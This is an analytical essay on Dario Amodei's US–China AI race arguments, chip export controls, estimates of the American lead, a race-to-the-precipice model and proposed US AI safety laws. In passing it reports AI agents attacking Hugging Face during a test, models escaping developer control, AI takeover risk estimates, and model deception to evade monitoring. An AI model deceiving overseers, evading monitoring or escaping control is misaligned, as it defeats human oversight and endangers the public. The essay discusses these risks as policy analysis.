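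Lobbyists found the argument useful too. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a website where opponents of SB 1047, a California bill, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. The bill would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. In comments submitted for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

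The argument is easy to adopt because people can agree that America must win without agreeing on what winning means. Biden's officials took it to mean keeping advanced chips out of China. David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, took it to mean getting the world to use American technology, and he preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but dropped much of the policy that Amodei had drawn from it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the administration also rescinded Biden's basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies within days of taking office, and later titled its AI plan "Winning the Race".

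By September Amodei was asking American companies to slow down, and the Trump administration was answering calls for restraint by warning about falling behind. Amodei had helped to make that argument familiar, and it was now an obstacle to his own proposal. He can't control how other people use his reasoning, and Bessent's version is a poor summary of it. But officials were always most likely to pick up the part that didn't require them to do anything.

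Something similar may happen in China. Sacks, the New America researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out. The plan opens with a line about a race for global dominance, and one Chinese participant said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The participant was reacting to a government document, not to an essay by Amodei, but his critics describe the same mechanism, in which people in each country who want to go carefully have to explain why the other side's declared intention to win doesn't matter.

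Talk of a race can also limit what people are willing to discuss. 404 Media objected that Amodei's export-controls essay offered only two futures, when people could also choose not to turn AI into a weapon. Mowshowitz supports export controls but doesn't think an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes. When Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation, conservatives accused him of schmoozing with Chinese officials. Such accusations could discourage other politicians from proposing inspections.

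Belief in an AI race can harm even people who doubt that there is one. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military competition in AI is not really an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. But it warns that armies that think they are racing could cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

### The gap that wasn't there

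In the late 1950s, leading American experts thought the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles far faster than the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, who was one of them at RAND, recalled in a memoir quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that they believed they "were again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

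The race began as a mistake, because the missile gap was in America's favor. By late 1961, satellite photographs had revealed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The United States deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles anyway. The race became real when the Soviet Union then built so many that by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than America did. The American build-up was surely one reason for this, though the Soviet Union had others, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

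Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a similar worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, and asked how researchers could describe the rush to develop AI in ways that encouraged cooperation. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small number of talented researchers and China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

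In a 2025 follow-up, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote more bluntly that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In his view, the people who promote the stronger versions of this story are almost all in the West, many of them stand to gain, and the AGI race that does exist is mainly between American companies. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found other critics making similar complaints, including that the idea exaggerates what China can do and feeds a military build-up that then seems to justify it.

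Some of the evidence on China supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. AI+, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. Transformer, in an article that draws on research Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that the government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, as a serious national project would require.

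But "fiction" is too strong a word for the competition as a whole. *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Xi Jinping called on China to "secure a competitive edge in AI", though he didn't name the United States. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, one participant said that some people on both sides absolutely see it as a race, though he thought Americans overrate competition with China as the motive for their policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge of fiction is most convincing when he applies it only to the claim that the Chinese government is sprinting for superintelligence in order to dominate the world.

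This makes the missile gap an imperfect comparison. Experts in the 1950s were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, an error that satellite photographs could correct. Today anyone can download and test many of China's best models, and few people doubt that America is ahead. If Americans are making a mistake, it is about what Chinese leaders want, which satellites can't observe.

The Bulletin article says that some sprints are justified, and recommends gathering extensive intelligence about a rival's abilities and intentions and assessing it soberly. Amodei could accept that advice, but he would be easier to defend if he had followed it in his essays, where he writes much more about what China's government could do with powerful AI than about whether it is trying to build it first.

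### How much of this is Amodei's doing

Mateusz gives Amodei a large share of the responsibility. He writes that the case for racing to a decisive advantage became prominent only in 2024, and that *Machines of Loving Grace* was one of the two documents that did most to spread it. The other was *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. A month after Amodei's essay came out, the congressional commission on China called for its Manhattan Project for AGI.

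That sequence fits the accusation, but it doesn't show that Amodei influenced the commissioners, or even that they had read him. Aschenbrenner's essay had appeared four months earlier and called much more forcefully for a national effort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) mentions reports that his work influenced people in American policy circles. The paper also names Amodei and Altman together as saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI first, which makes it hard to credit or blame either man separately.

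This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of Amodei's essays, because it shows officials repeating an argument that he and many other people had made. An experiment could better measure the effect on the public. Researchers could randomly assign people to read his passage on China, a version that treats the race as avoidable, or nothing, and then ask whether they would support a joint pause and whether they think China would honor it. They would need both questions because someone can want a pause and be convinced that it is impossible. But the readers who matter most are a small number of officials in Washington and Beijing, and researchers can't randomly assign them essays. Those officials' memos and meeting notes would be better evidence, if historians ever get to see them.

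American policy also took shape too early for the essays to have created it. Paul Triolo writes in the *Cairo Review* that a general concern about misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a concern about China in 2021 and 2022. The Biden administration imposed its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, two years before *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei may have influenced officials privately before then, but that would be a criticism of his lobbying rather than his writing.

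The rivalry predates Amodei's essays. In 2017, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, and China set a goal of leading by 2030. That same year, according to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Well before Amodei wrote any of the essays, the Hoover Institution published an account of a worsening security dilemma between the United States and China that AI risked becoming part of.

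Other people have also been far less restrained than Amodei, who spends much more of his time on what could go wrong. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation.

But Amodei's moderation may give him an influence that the others lack. Readers who worry about AI can discount Andreessen because he already opposed safety rules. They can't as easily discount Amodei when he says that stopping isn't an option, because he has warned for years that AI could escape human control. Mowshowitz noticed that one summary of the January essay presented Amodei as the reasonable person between two extremes, and that summary was seen three million times. If the essays did normalize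 a race, they probably did it among people who would otherwise have pushed hardest for a pause.

Amodei's strongest defense is honesty. If he believes that China would carry on, keeping quiet about it to improve the odds of an agreement would manipulate his readers. It could also hurt any government it misled, because countries need accurate forecasts of their rivals, including unwelcome ones. In the game with the table above, suppose the true chance that the rival will hold back is 0.5. A government persuaded that the chance was 0.7 would hold back and get 2 on average, when it could have got 2.5 by racing.

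An honest forecaster, however, has to explain more here than when predicting the weather, because the chance that China would hold back depends on whether the United States stops first, what it offers, and what kind of inspections it accepts in return. Leaving out those conditions makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Amodei can avoid this without hiding his pessimism by saying which American policies he is assuming.

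### Three passages

A reader can't measure an essay's influence by looking at it, but can ask whether a passage merely describes a race or also excuses one. These questions help:

- Does Amodei give evidence of what the rival intends, as well as what it could do?
- Does he treat his own side's behavior as one of the things the rival will react to?
- Does he say what would make him change course?
- Would he accept the same passage from a Chinese author, with the countries swapped?

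The passage about a bipolar or unipolar world in the export-controls essay is fairly measured in tone. Amodei admits that an American lead might not last and, as NBC DFW reported, wrote that he didn't see the researchers at DeepSeek "themselves as adversaries". He gives reasons for thinking that China could turn AI to military use very effectively, but he doesn't consider how China would respond to losing access to the chips, and neither of his two futures includes an agreement. The argument also reads awkwardly if the two countries are swapped. As 404 Media pointed out, the United States also directs talent and money to military AI, and OpenAI had already formed a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company. The passage is a forecast and a policy recommendation, and it normalizes the race mainly through what it leaves out.

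The claim in the January 2026 essay that authoritarian countries would keep going does worse. Amodei's reasons, AI's value and the lack of enforcement, would apply to almost any pair of rivals, so they aren't evidence about Chinese leaders. The passage also fails the swap test. If a Chinese official made the same argument, Amodei would have no good answer that didn't also count against his own conclusion. He leaves a little room for doubt, but of everything he has published about the race, this passage comes closest to making it seem that no one has a choice.

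In his September plan, by contrast, Amodei treats the pace of American companies as a choice, explains what changed his mind and seeks an agreement with authoritarian governments. A Chinese author could propose most of that, and Amodei would presumably welcome it. But he also wants Washington to keep denying China powerful chips in the meantime, and it is hard to imagine him welcoming a Chinese plan for a joint slowdown that began by cutting off America's chip supply.

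## How much safety time a lead over China could buy

Amodei doubts that China would join a pause, so his plan depends on how long the United States could slow down alone and still finish first. On ChinaTalk, he gave the example of using six months of a two-year lead to slow down. "A gap greater than two years isn't feasible," he said, so his plan could not provide decades of extra time.

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei did not say how many months a lead could buy. He thought the buffer would allow "a slight moderation" in the pace of AI while democracies still moved fast enough to "comfortably beat" the autocracies. In a footnote, he explained that chip controls could delay China for only a few years because, given longer, it will build its own chips.

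The buffer is therefore useful only if the danger arrives while the controls still work, since no government can save it for later. If developers reach powerful AI in 2028, the United States may have some months to spare, but by 2040 the lead from the controls will probably be gone.

### Working out the buffer

The buffer is what remains of a lead after two deductions:

buffer = lead − margin − losses

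The margin is how far ahead the leader still wants to be at the finish, which would be more than a week against a rival it feared. The losses are the time the rival gains by stealing models, copying them or smuggling chips. In Amodei's example, the lead is 24 months and the buffer is 6, which leaves 18 months for the margin and the losses. He didn't say how he would divide that time between the two.

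Amodei already had reason to think the real lead was much shorter. A few days before the interview, in his essay on export controls, he had judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. A country with a lead of 7 to 10 months could not set aside 18 months, and if it used a quarter of its lead for safety, as in his example, it would get about two months.

The lead doesn't seem to have grown since. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, estimated it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing center, found in April that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into an index of capability, calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since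 2023. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The table shows the buffer for each of these leads, calculated in two ways. The first uses a quarter of the lead as the buffer. The second assumes the leader wants to finish three months ahead and will lose two months to theft and copying.

| Estimate of the lead | Lead in months | A quarter of the lead | Lead minus five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's target | 24 | 6 | 19 |
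| Amodei on DeepSeek, January 2025 | 7–10 | about 2 | 2–5 |
| Wang, November 2026 | 6–9 | about 2 | 1–4 |
| Epoch AI's smallest gap since 2023 | 4 | 1 | none |

The five-month figure is made up, and the last column may subtract a little too much. A gap measured by testing real Chinese models already reflects the chips China has smuggled and the models it has copied, so only future losses need subtracting. But even with nothing subtracted, a lead of six to nine months is shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger. The United States could not take that much extra time and stay ahead unless China also slowed down or the lead grew a lot.

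### Why estimates of the gap differ

Some reports make the gap look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who found that Chinese models scored 6% below American ones in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% by October, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting Chinese progress.

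A gap in scores is hard to convert into months. If one model gets 97 out of 100 questions right and another gets 94, they are about 3% apart, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. Removing those last mistakes might take a developer a long time, or no time at all. User ratings raise a similar problem. In the March 2026 ratings in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one, from Alibaba, scored 1,449. On the chess scale that these ratings imitate, a 54-point gap means people would prefer the American model about 58% of the time. Many of them are asking for things that both models do well.

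The gap looks wider for cyberattacks than for everyday work, where a Chinese model can be close behind. In preliminary tests in July, British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking tasks than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Even estimates in months are less precise than they look, because companies release models in jumps. A Chinese model may fall between two American ones released five months apart, so the estimate depends on which one an analyst compares it with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's progress and measure the distance between the lines. CAISI also compared only released models, and unreleased ones could make the lead larger or smaller.

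Still, three quite different estimates put the gap at around seven or eight months, about where Amodei put it in January 2025. This is awkward for Amodei, who predicted in a footnote to the export-controls essay that the controls would greatly increase the difference in chips between DeepSeek and the big American companies. The United States did keep a large advantage in chips, about sevenfold by Wang's count, but it didn't lead to anything like a two-year lead. Amodei can answer that the controls were never as tight as he wanted, and that without them China might have caught up completely. In June he called them "a major contributor" to the American lead. We can't know how large the lead would have been without them.

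### Why a month of delay costs more than it used to

The faster AI improves, the further a country falls behind if it stops for a month. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while models that don't reason have improved by only 6 points a year. A three-month delay would put a country 1.5 points behind at the slower pace and 3.5 at the faster one. If the pace doubled again, as METR estimates it recently has at Anthropic on some tasks, the same delay would put it 7 points behind.

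Suppose the United States is 7 points ahead in capability and stops, while China keeps improving. At 6 points a year, China would catch up in 14 months. At 14 points a year it would take six months, and at 28 it would take three. The faster China improves, the less time the same lead gives the United States.

There are signs that this is already happening. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, the ones anyone can download, have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, it would take closed models nearly seven months to pull that far ahead, so the frontier has probably been moving faster than that this year. (This compares open models with closed ones, not China with America, although many of the best open models are Chinese.)

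An advantage in chips also gives a shorter lead when progress is faster. At the illustrative rate used earlier, effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, so a sevenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of about nine months. If AI that did its own research produced the same growth in half a year, the same advantage would give a lead of less than five months.

Amodei has a good reply, which is that the leader would get this faster research first. A follower with few chips can't run as many AI researchers, so its progress might speed up much less, and the gap could widen. But a leader that stops to check its models gives up that extra speed while it waits.

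### Where the lead leaks away

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted chips based on a combination of their computing power and how quickly they communicate with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which communicated more slowly and was legal to sell. Developers found ways to train models on it anyway, as Amodei told ChinaTalk, and the administration closed that loophole a year later. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which is poor at training models but good at running them. Amodei wanted to ban that too, because reinforcement learning depends partly on running models.

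The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, then agreed in July to let them resume. In August Nvidia promised the government 15% of its revenue from them. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule letting officials consider such sales case by case. So the American government was loosening its chip export controls for much of the time in which Amodei hoped they would create a two-year lead.

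Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses projections by IFP to show how much decisions about chip exports matter. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if the government also allowed direct sales of one of Nvidia's best chips, only about twice as much. If those ratios lasted, at twelvefold growth a year they would give the United States a lead of about 17, 11 and 3 months, respectively. By this calculation, smuggling shortens the lead by about half a year, and open sales would shorten it by another eight months. Alexander himself thinks a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years.

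Safety rules would shorten the lead very little by comparison. Alexander estimates that the AI safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold and the lead by around three days. A government could therefore require companies to test their models and publish the results without having a two-year lead. It would need a buffer for more drastic steps, such as holding back a finished model for months or slowing the research that leads to the next one.

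Judging by Wang's figure of seven times as much computing power, the worst outcome in Alexander's article hasn't happened. The H200 is older than the chip in that calculation, and Beijing has sometimes discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips. But reducing the leaks would be fairly cheap. Alexander reports that the office responsible for stopping smuggling gets about $50 million a year for its work on chips, and that experts say this isn't enough.

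Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, which lets them use the chips without importing them. A Biden rule from January 2025 would have limited this, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

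This may be one of the more effective controls. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. Doubling the interval from six months to a year would make Moonshot's newest model about three months older on average, even if each release were as good as before. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as the United States tightens chip controls and cracks down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Nine months would be a real gain over six, but it is only the top of the range that Wang already gives.

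Amodei wants Congress to go further. The OVERWATCH bill would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with weapons sales. The MATCH bill would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same limits as the United States on chipmaking machines. Neither had become law by early December, though The Washington Sun reported that Congress was considering tighter chip controls in its annual defense bill.

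Theft could shrink the lead far more than smuggling, because a spy who copies a finished model erases the whole lead in training at once. Responding to Amodei's essay on export controls, Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* that China and several other countries would by default be able to steal the first models smarter than almost all humans more or less immediately. He allowed that they might still lack the chips to run enough copies to compete.

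Amodei told ChinaTalk that protecting the most powerful models from theft by foreign governments for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which will become good at defending computers. He also said that a thief can easily run a stolen model but will find it much harder to use it to develop the next one, because its makers built it for their own equipment.

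A company that finishes a dangerous model and then spends six months studying it gives spies six more months to steal it. If they have a 5% chance of succeeding each month, they have about a 26% chance over the six months. The company could improve its security first, but that also takes time.

Copying is harder to prevent without giving up something else Amodei wants. In the interview, he proposed renting American models to China for work such as designing cancer drugs, while blocking military requests. That would share the benefits of AI without handing over the models, but a rival could train its own model on any answer a customer receives. Companies can watch for suspicious patterns of use, and Amodei hoped researchers would develop a statistical test for whether one model has learned from another. He expected preventing copying to be a continuing struggle, like the rest of computer security.

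### Do the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for a Chinese one. Huawei gets more customers, more money and more engineers who know how to use its products. On this view, export controls gain a few years now but create a stronger competitor later.

Amodei expects the decisive period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He told ChinaTalk that the 10 to 15 years Chinese chipmakers need to catch up are "like an eternity" by comparison. In another footnote to the January essay, he wrote that he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away. He argued that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America does, so selling it chips only helps it in the meantime.

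Beijing's behavior in 2025 supports him on that point. When the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials urged companies not to buy the chips, which suggests that the government doesn't want to depend on Nvidia. Alexander makes the same argument from history, writing that China has repeatedly adopted foreign technology and then produced its own version.

But pressure can make even a determined country move faster. Alexander mentions the argument that making its own chips is now roughly China's fifth national priority, and that a large American lead might make it the first. He dismisses this as too clever, because it means keeping the lead small now to have a bigger one later. The argument deserves a little more consideration. If the controls cause China to catch up in 2037 instead of 2040, they do no harm if powerful AI arrives in 2028, but quite a lot if it arrives in 2038.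 So Amodei's answer depends on his timeline more than he admits in his footnote.

Limits on selling China chipmaking machines are easier to defend than limits on selling it chips, because they make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to meet any extra demand that the chip limits create. Amodei wants both, and he supports the existing limits on repairing machines that China has already bought.

### What researchers could do with a few months

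Even if the United States ends up with two or three months for safety work, that is far less than the many years or even decades Tegmark and Lifland want. Larsen and Dean doubted that even one year would be enough.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give one of the main reasons to doubt that extra time would buy much safety. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail. With an AI capable of killing everyone, they argue, developers have to succeed the first time, and tests on weaker systems may not reveal how a stronger one will behave. If they are right, three more months of testing would do more to reassure developers than to make AI safe. Mowshowitz's discussion of the January essay includes a similar complaint, that humanity is about to take a path likely to kill everyone and the responsible company can at most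 moderate it slightly.

Other researchers think a short delay could be very valuable if it came at the right moment. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt compared several situations. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 20% if the leading company is two to nine months ahead and willing to spend much of that time on safety. He put it at about 45% if the company isn't willing to give up much time and only a small group of its employees takes the problem seriously. These are one person's guesses, and the situations differ in more than the number of months. But the lead in the first situation is close to the one the United States has now, and Greenblatt thinks the willingness to use it for safety matters enormously.

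The months are most valuable near the critical point because researchers could then study the system they are worried about instead of a weaker one. They could test it at length, look inside it for signs of deception, and retrain it if they found any. They could also use large numbers of AI systems to do safety research. If AI made that research ten times faster, a three-month delay would allow as much work as two and a half years at today's speed.

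That is probably too optimistic. If half of the work depends on people deciding what to look for and whether to believe the results, making the other half ten times faster makes the whole only 1.8 times faster. Three months of work would then accomplish what would otherwise take about five and a half. The AI researchers might also have the faults they are looking for. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents is encouraging, but people still did parts of the work, and those parts are the most likely to stay slow.

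Much of the disagreement is about how long a solution will take. If it is equally likely to take any length of time up to five years, three extra months would raise the chance of finishing in time by 5 percentage points. If the range is up to 50 years, they would raise it by only half a point. Even half a point is well worth having when everyone's life is at stake, but someone who believes the longer estimate would be foolish to rely on those three months and would do better to work toward an international agreement.

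Amodei is hopeful about research on steering AI, so the extra time for safety work from a modest lead over China looks useful to him. People who are more pessimistic about that research can accept everything he says about chips and still think the extra time would be far too short.

### Whether the leader would spend its lead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how a lead affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody.

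A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the rival. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and overtake, which is worth almost s − Δ. It has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, and that simplifies to:

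s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the gap doubles to 0.4, the risk falls to 20%. Amodei's argument for a buffer holds in this model.

By the same formula, export controls could increase the lead and still make everyone less safe. If they widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk would rise from 60% to 70%. Amodei could say that enmity between the two governments was already high and that the chip controls add little to it. That may be true, but he would need to show it.

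Adding teams also raises the risk, because a large lead becomes less likely. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With enmity at 1, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The three philosophers also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This is surprising for anyone who wants companies to be more open, but the model leaves out agreements that openness might make possible.

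An American company's nearest rival is another American company. In Stanford's March ratings, the model closest to Anthropic's came from Elon Musk's xAI and was 8 points behind, while the best Chinese model was 54 behind. Export controls can widen the lead over China but not the lead over other American companies. A company that slowed down for six months might still be ahead of DeepSeek, but it would fall behind several competitors in California. This is why Amodei says that democracies also need a common legal framework for their own companies.

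The model also assumes that a team gains nothing from winning by a wider margin, so the leader willingly gives up its whole lead in return for safety. Real leaders have other uses for the time, such as keeping a military advantage or selling better products sooner. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he hoped America would use its lead to negotiate international rules for AI from a position of strength, which it couldn't do if it had already given up that lead.

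American companies have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average since 2023, but for most of that time they sped up. They may have done more safety work than they would have in a closer race, but it is hard to find cases before the autumn of 2026 where they slowed down to do it. Even in Amodei's example, the six months of safety work are voluntary. Export controls restrict which chips American companies may sell and to whom, but they don't require the companies that benefit from them to delay a model.

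## Whether the proposed laws would slow development

Amodei's plan for using a lead over China needs a domestic law that makes American companies slow down together. But until the autumn of 2026, the laws he supported would mostly have given the public more information about AI without slowing its development. In September he asked for limits on the speed of development, and in November he outlined a law that could impose them.

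### Transparency first

In the January essay, Amodei wanted governments to intervene as narrowly as possible, starting with transparency. He had been wary of broader rules since 2024, when California's legislature was debating SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to adopt a safety plan before training a very large model. It would also have barred them from releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

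Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 in a letter that LessWrong users discussed under *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. It recommended "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state would punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of deciding how they should prevent them. After lawmakers amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom later vetoed the bill.

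The following year Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and pay fines if they break their commitments. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed, and that rivals had adopted similar ones "while vigorously competing at the frontier". If companies could follow these practices and still race, a law requiring the practices won't slow them much.

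The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic had concerns about that version, partly because it found some of the definitions too broad or unclear. The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December dropped the ban and follows SB 53 closely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise found that the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing.

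SB 53 may not cover many of today's leading models. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic called this threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it.

### Testing modeled on aviation

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. He wanted the government to regulate advanced AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block deployment of any model that posed unacceptable risks.

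Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to hire an independent evaluator, who could use the developer's most capable models and read its unredacted risk reports. An agency could act if a developer skipped the evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or didn't get enough time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe.

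The comparison with aviation makes Anthropic's framework sound a little stricter than it is. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, a company could release a model without prior approval, and the agency would step in only after finding a violation.

Anthropic lists three remedies. The agency could seek fines against a company for deploying a model with inadequate safeguards, stop the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models already deployed. None of these would stop a company from training a model.

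It isn't clear whether the remedies would apply to models that developers use internally. Anthropic would require developers to report on any internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they sell, and it describes such models as "deployed" internally. A lawyer could therefore argue that a ban on deployment covers them. But Anthropic never says so, and in the essay Amodei writes about blocking or reversing a model's release.

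### What a company can do with an unreleased model

A rule about releases works well against some of the four dangers. Terrorists and criminals generally need access to a model before they can misuse it, so keeping it off the market helps. But a model can escape its developer's control, or speed up AI research, before it is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI itself was running.

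Automated research is the hardest case for these laws. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can do most of the work of designing its successor, and the agency blocks its release. The company loses sales, but it can still use the model to design that successor, which is what worried the evaluator. By the time the agency allows the release, the company may have built something much more capable.

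Blocking a release might even speed up research, because the company would need fewer chips to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making its models more capable. If the block freed another 10% and the company moved it into research, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would be about 7% faster. But lost revenue would tend to slow research, since investors pay for the next model partly because they expect to profit from the last one. The overall effect on the pace of research is uncertain and probably small.

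So the June proposal could protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would do little to stop American companies from using whatever time export controls gain to race each other.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

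Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

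Evaluators would need no license, could certify themselves, and could take payment from the companies they check. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The main rival bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has licensing requirements. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text as published by Trahan's office, also classes a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

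Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same laws, but Hashim writes that Anthropic's version would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order to restrict the development of a frontier model would probably be harder than it is now.

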